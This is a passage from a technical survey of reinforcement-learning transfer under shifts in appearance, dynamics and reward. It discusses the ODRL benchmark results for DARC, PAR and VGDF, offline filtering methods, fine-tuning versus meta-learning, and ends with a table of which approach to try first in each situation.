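| FB with a label for each training environment | 0.10 | 0.08 | 50 | 0.00 |
| Belief-FB | 0.40 | 0.45 | 550 | 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.61 | 0.55 | 640 | 0.55 |

The label raised the Point Mass score from 0.20 to 0.92 under familiar dynamics, but the network cannot use a label for a new environment. Inferring h from experience worked much better in new environments, though Rotation-FB's score on Point Mass still fell from 0.88 to 0.55.

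Before each test, the agent received one trajectory of random exploration from the new environment. The experiment therefore counts as domain adaptation with unrewarded target transitions, although no weights changed. The agent performed poorly when the trajectory was shorter than a full episode of 100 steps. Bobrin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few kinds of change, and that random exploration may reveal too little in more complex environments.

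### When colour becomes the goal

Searching for a better z cannot recover information that never reaches the policy. For example, the LUSR encoder removed the racing game's colours from the policy's input. This helped the policy transfer because the reward did not depend on colour.

Suppose a new reward makes colour the goal. At every fork, one branch is red and the other grey, and the car earns 1 point for taking the red branch and loses 1 point for taking the grey one. Red is on the left half the time, and the branches are otherwise identical. An encoder that ignores colour gives both kinds of fork the same latent vector. The policy must therefore turn left with the same probability p at both, and its expected reward per fork is

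½ [ p − (1 − p) ] + ½ [ (1 − p) − p ] = 0.

A policy that could see the colours would earn 1 point at every fork.

Telling the agent about the new reward does not help. Its successor features are the same at both kinds of fork, so no choice of weights can make it turn left at one and right at the other. In the rewarded examples, left turns earn 1 point half the time and lose 1 point half the time, so regression estimates their value as zero. LoLA would compare many policies that all average zero.

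Touati and Ollivier describe a way to make this trade-off deliberately. If designers know that future rewards will depend on only part of the state, they can train B on that part alone, which leaves less to learn. In Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier trained B on the character's position, so the agent could pursue any reward based on position but not, for instance, one based on how many pellets remained.

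Fixing the racing car has to start with the encoder. Engineers could train a new encoder that preserves colour, or restore the discarded domain code if it records which branch is red. Either way, the policy needs further training, because it was never rewarded for steering by colour.

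## Which approach helps in which case?

Researchers usually test a new method on tasks they chose themselves. DARC was tested mainly on robots with disabled joints, PAR on robots with restricted joints or resized limbs, and DADS on tasks with added noise, so their published scores can't be used to rank them. A direct comparison tests several methods on the same tasks with the same amount of target data. The broadest one covers dynamics shifts.

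### ODRL

*ODRL* is a benchmark of 122 simulated tasks. In each one, the source and target have the same states, actions and rewards but different dynamics.

| Robot | What changes in the target | Size of the change | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four walking or running robots | Friction or gravity | 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times normal | 32 |
| The same four | Range of certain joints | Three levels | 24 |
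| The same four | Size of legs, feet or torso | Three levels | 24 |
| A four-legged ant in a maze | Layout of the walls | Six layouts in each of three sizes | 18 |
| A hand with 24 degrees of freedom | Range of finger joints, or finger length | A half, a quarter or an eighth of normal | 24 |

The source and target domains can each be online, where the agent can act freely, or offline, where it has only logged data. This gives four settings. For example, a carmaker with a simulator and a recorded test drive has an online source and an offline target.

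The benchmark scores only the return in the target, by the formula

score = 100 · (J − J_random) / (J_expert − J_random),

where J is the policy's return and the other two are the returns of a random and an expert policy. If a random policy earns 200 and an expert 4,200, a policy that earns 3,200 scores 75.

The main comparison tested DARC, PAR and VGDF against three simpler methods, all based on SAC, on 24 tasks with both domains online. One of the simpler methods trained on transitions from both domains without correction, another weighted source transitions by their estimated likelihood ratio, and the third trained in the source and then continued in the target. Each method had one million steps in the source and 100,000 in the target, with five random seeds.

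| Method | Walking robots | Robot hand | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAR | Best overall | Failed | Failed |
| VGDF | About as good as PAR | Poor | Failed |
| DARC | Uneven, and poor for an ant with shortened legs | Among the best two | Failed |
| Likelihood weighting | Uneven | Among the best two, but often below DARC | Failed |
| Mixed data, no correction | Good for many kinds of change | Poor | Failed |
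| Fine-tuning | Often poor after changes in gravity or body shape | Poor | Failed |

No method performed best in every setting. On the hand tasks, PAR often overestimated values severely, and VGDF depends on models of the target dynamics, which are hard to learn for a hand with so many joints. Kirk and colleagues had expected something similar for generalisation, arguing that the problems are so varied that improving performance in some settings may reduce it in others.

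Some of the failures may be due to tuning. The benchmark generally used the same settings for a method across tasks, including a penalty strength of 0.1 for PAR, whereas Lyu and colleagues had chosen PAR's penalty separately for each task in their earlier experiments. Lyu is also *ODRL*'s first author, so bias against PAR is unlikely to explain its poor results on the hand.

### Why plain mixing works so well

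Uncorrected mixing works surprisingly well, given that half the transitions in each update come from the wrong physics. The sampling method may explain part of this. *ODRL* describes drawing 128 transitions from each domain for every update. Because there are ten times as many source transitions as target ones, the agent trains on each target transition about ten times as often as on each source transition. If all the transitions were pooled and sampled uniformly, only about 9 per cent of those drawn would come from the target domain.

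Where the two data sets cover a situation equally, this sampling trains the value estimates on the average dynamics

P_mix = ½ P_source + ½ P_target.

Suppose a car that brakes 15 metres from an obstacle always stops safely on the dry source road and always crashes on the wet target road. In the mixed data, braking at that distance leads to a crash half the time, which is usually enough to make the car brake earlier, as it should on the wet road. If the target were the dry road, the same mixture would make the car needlessly cautious. Mixing therefore resembles domain randomisation with two contexts, one of which is the real target. The benchmark did not test this explanation, but the explanation suggests that a fair comparison should include how often each method samples target data.

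The size of the dynamics gap was also a poor guide to difficulty. In one group of tests with logged data from the target domain, almost all methods did well on a simulated ant whose ankles had lost four fifths of their range, probably because it could still move its hips and find other ways to walk.

### What the mazes measured

In the mazes, the ant receives a reward only when it reaches the goal, and no method achieved a meaningful return after the walls moved. *ODRL* concludes that methods that work from the state have difficulty adapting a policy across barriers. However, when the benchmark's designers trained SAC directly in the target mazes, it had not reached the goal after five million steps, 50 times the number allowed in the comparison. Most of the competing methods build on SAC, so they may have failed as much because the reward is hard to find as because the policy is hard to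 transfer. To collect successful maze runs for the logs, the designers had to give the ant a sequence of intermediate goals.

On the hand tasks, SAC also learned nothing useful in five million target steps, but DARC learned well enough for the designers to use it to record their expert logs. This is some evidence that source experience can make a hard target task learnable.

### Choosing a policy before deployment

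A high return in the simulator does not guarantee a high return in the target, so an engineer cannot reliably pick the best of several trained policies by source return alone. *ODRL* compared source and target returns on two tasks and found no dependable relation. For an ant with half the usual friction, VGDF's policy did well in the target although it was weak in the source, while DARC and likelihood weighting did fairly well in the source and badly in the target. Two tasks are too few to establish how common such reversals are.

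The reversals happen because behaviour that earns more reward in the source domain can do worse in the target domain. For example, a car that brakes late earns more reward than a careful one on a dry simulated road, but crashes more on a real wet road. Correcting the source rewards does not remove this problem, as Guo and colleagues pointed out about DARC.

Source return is therefore also a poor basis for deciding when to stop training or how strong to make PAR's penalty. Those choices need target trials, which should be counted as part of the method's target data. The closer the candidates are in performance, the more trials are needed. Suppose returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 20 points. If one policy is 25 points better than another, about 10 episodes of each give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the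 difference is 5 points, the same chance requires about 250 episodes of each. When a trial can wreck a robot, it makes sense to use the few available trials to rule out bad policies rather than to choose between good ones.

### When one domain is only a log

When the source data is a fixed log and the agent can still interact with the target environment, *ODRL* often found worse results with expert logs than with logs of mixed quality. An expert log covers a narrow range of situations, and its actions suit the source dynamics. Consistent with this, when the log came from an expert, methods that lowered the estimated values of unfamiliar actions could beat methods that imitated the logged actions.

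RLPD did very well in this setting, although it has no correction for changed dynamics, and it was the only method to do well consistently on the hand tasks. It trains an ensemble of value networks on both domains and normalises their activations, which limits overestimation. Starting from a stronger algorithm may therefore matter more than adding a correction to SAC.

Offline targets were harder. The logs for the walking robots and the hand had only 5,000 transitions, because the designers thought a large log might make the source unnecessary. Logs of random behaviour seldom led to a useful policy, and even expert target logs did not guarantee a good one.

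More recent papers report exact scores for learning from two logs. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) compared its method, DROCO, with IGDF and OTDF, which filter source transitions, and with IQL, an offline algorithm without such a filter. The table averages the published scores over four robots.

| Source log | Target log | IQL | IGDF | OTDF | DROCO |
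|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Medium | 58 | 60 | 54 | 66 |
| Medium | Expert | 71 | 76 | 78 | 85 |
| Expert | Medium | 62 | 64 | 65 | 76 |
| Expert | Expert | 78 | 83 | 97 | 96 |

OTDF's advantage over IQL depended on the quality of the logs. It scored 18 points higher on average when the source and target logs both came from experts, but scored lower than IQL for every robot when both were of medium quality. Filtering can only select from existing transitions, and selecting those closest to a mediocre target log may favour mediocre behaviour. DROCO scored higher than IQL in all 16 cases, though in one case by only a tenth of a point.

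The rankings change from paper to paper. *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (2025) reports results on tasks including five with a half cheetah and three with a hopper. OTDF scored below plain IQL on seven of these eight tasks, and IGDF on six. The paper's own filter, DVDF, also considers how valuable a source transition is. When the joints were changed, adding DVDF raised the total scores of IGDF and OTDF by 26 and 27 per cent respectively. But on the eight tasks above, plain IQL still had the highest average, 39.9, against 38.9 for the better of the two combinations. An engineer should therefore run the uncorrected algorithm first and adopt a filter only if it beats that result on the robot in question.

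Explicit correction looks better when the source is a live simulator and the target log contains demonstrations. *Bridging Dynamics Gaps via Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge for Cross-Domain Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aligns simulated dynamics with the demonstrations and adjusts the rewards. In one test with changed gravity, its method scored 53.2, compared with 51.0 for DARAIL and 47.7 for DARC. Baselines that did not align the dynamics did consistently worse. The method's lead over DARAIL is small, and the result comes from the paper that proposes the method.

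### Fine-tuning or learning to learn?

Fine-tuning did poorly in several of the dynamics tests, but it has worked better after broad pretraining. The main alternative in that setting is meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to learn new tasks quickly. In each round of training, the agent gets a little experience of a task and is then scored on how well it performs. This rewards the agent for adapting well, whereas ordinary multi-task pretraining rewards only performance on the training tasks.

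By 2022, researchers in image classification had found that simple pretraining and fine-tuning could match elaborate meta-learning. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) found the same for agents that learn from images. Pretraining on many tasks and then fine-tuning on a new one did at least as well as three meta-learning algorithms and needed less computation. The paper recommended using this method as a standard baseline and testing on harder benchmarks. This agrees with Packer and colleagues' earlier finding that standard algorithms generalised better than RL², a meta-learning scheme.

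Later experiments suggest that the success of fine-tuning depends heavily on the agent's earlier training. The agents in *ODRL* and Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout agents had practised in only one source domain, whereas those in the 2022 study had practised many tasks, which probably gave them more reusable skills. But even a broadly pretrained agent can lose skills during fine-tuning, as Sikchi and colleagues' humanoid did.

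None of these later experiments repeats the comparison with meta-learning. The case for learning to adapt may also be stronger now that policies can have longer memories. A policy like LocoFormer, which adapts without changing its weights, could help a robot that would fall over before fine-tuning had finished.

### Fine-tuning robot models with rewards

Vision-language-action models usually learn by copying demonstrations, a form of supervised learning. Reinforcement learning can then train them further by rewarding successful attempts. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compared fine-tuning with each method under visual shifts, semantic shifts (in the meaning of the task) and execution shifts (in carrying out the movement).

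Reinforcement learning generalised better than further imitation under semantic and execution shifts, and about equally well under visual ones. This is plausibly because a model trained by trial and error has to learn to recover from its own mistakes, while a demonstration of a perfect grasp contains no mistakes to recover from. However, trial and error in the same scenery does not expose the model to new lighting or textures. Of the algorithms tested, PPO worked better than GRPO and DPO, which were developed for language models.

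Liu and colleagues' 2026 tests of TT-VLA partly check whether the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on the kind of shift. Before any adaptation during the test, OpenVLA-RL's success rate was higher than OpenVLA's by about 45 percentage points with new positions or movements, 36 points with new objects or instructions, and 39 points with a new appearance. The gain under visual shifts was therefore at least as large as the gain under semantic ones. But the tests were not designed to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, and a model that is better at the basic task will also succeed more often in new scenery. The results are stronger evidence that practice with rewards helps than that its benefit depends on the kind of shift.

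Practice with rewards takes a lot of resources on a real robot. *VLA-RFT* (2025) moves it into a learned simulator, a network that predicts the camera images a sequence of actions will produce, and reports greater robustness when conditions change unexpectedly. *VLA-RFT* uses GRPO, so the preference for PPO may not hold in every training setup.

### Randomisation and adaptation on the same task

Several experiments described earlier allow a direct comparison between varying the training conditions and adapting to the target. In the four PAD tests, training with random colours did better in two and adaptation did better in the other two. In robot grasping, CycleGAN's translated images worked better than randomised ones, but RCAN, which used no real images, did as well as RL-CycleGAN. For walking, RMA combined the two approaches and did better than randomisation alone.

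Randomisation tends to work better when its designers have correctly guessed how the environment will change, as they had for the colours in the Walker task. Adaptation is more useful when they have guessed wrong, or when no single action suits every variant of the task. Experiments by Hamed and colleagues showed that widening the randomisation ranges does not reliably make up for a wrong guess.

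Source data can also do harm. To measure this negative transfer, a researcher has to compare two returns in the target:

transfer gain = J(source and target data) − J(target data only).

The reused networks had a negative gain in one of Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout tests, while PAR had a positive gain in all its original tasks. The main comparison in *ODRL* does not include a run trained only on target data, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show which ones gained from the source domain.

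### Where comparisons are missing

Kirk and colleagues catalogued 55 environments, of which only one varied the dynamics alone and none varied only the reward. They called for new benchmarks with changing rewards and for others that test generalisation from offline data.

*ODRL* fills much of the gap for dynamics. Of the seven other benchmarks the paper compares it with, only CARL and Gym-extensions also change the dynamics within a task, and neither supplies offline logs. But each ODRL task has one source and one target, so the benchmark tests adaptation, and measuring generalisation over a distribution of contexts would require changes to its code. All its tasks are also simulations with one kind of change at a time, whereas a real robot can face several at once, such as wear and a wet floor.

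*ODRL* does not supply the missing comparisons under a change of reward, because its reward is the same in both domains. The experiments on successor features and forward-backward representations changed only the reward, but they did not include the corrections in *ODRL*, which solve a different problem.

Based on these results, the table below lists which approach to try first in each situation. "Tested" means an experiment compared the approach with an alternative in that situation, and "inferred" means the advice rests on theory or on results from a similar situation.

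| What changes | Target data available | Cost of target trials | What to try first | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the context, drawn as in training | None | Any | More training contexts, then augmentation and regularisation | Tested in generated games |
| Appearance | None | High | Randomised appearance, or a frozen pretrained encoder such as DINOv2 | Tested, with large differences between encoders |
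| Appearance | Images without rewards | High | A shared encoder such as LUSR's, or image translation | Tested in a racing game and in robot grasping |
| Appearance, with situations in new proportions | Images without rewards | High | Paired frames or partial matching instead of full alignment | Inferred from theory and imitation learning |
| Dynamics | None | High | Randomised physics, with the context inferred from recent steps | Tested in simulation and on a walking robot |
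| Dynamics of a walking robot | About 100,000 live steps | Low | Plain mixing, then PAR or VGDF | Tested in simulation by *ODRL* |
| Dynamics of a robot hand | About 100,000 live steps | Low | DARC | Tested in simulation by *ODRL* |
| Dynamics | About 5,000 logged transitions | High | An uncorrected offline algorithm, then filtering or corrected actions | Tested in simulation, with conflicting rankings |
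| Dynamics | A large log of good behaviour | High | Training on the target log alone | Inferred |
| Maze layout, with a rare reward | About 100,000 live steps | Low | A better way to explore, such as intermediate goals | Inferred, after every method in *ODRL* failed |
| Appearance and dynamics together | Transitions with rewards | Moderate | An encoder for whole sequences, such as BIFROST's | Tested in simulation and on one robot |
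| Objects, instructions or movements, for a vision-language-action model | None | High | Reinforcement fine-tuning with PPO before deployment | Tested on picking and placing |
| Reward, with a known formula | Transitions shared with the source | Any | Successor features or forward-backward representations | Tested in simulation |
| Reward, now based on something the encoder discards | Any | Any | A new encoder, then further policy training | Inferred |
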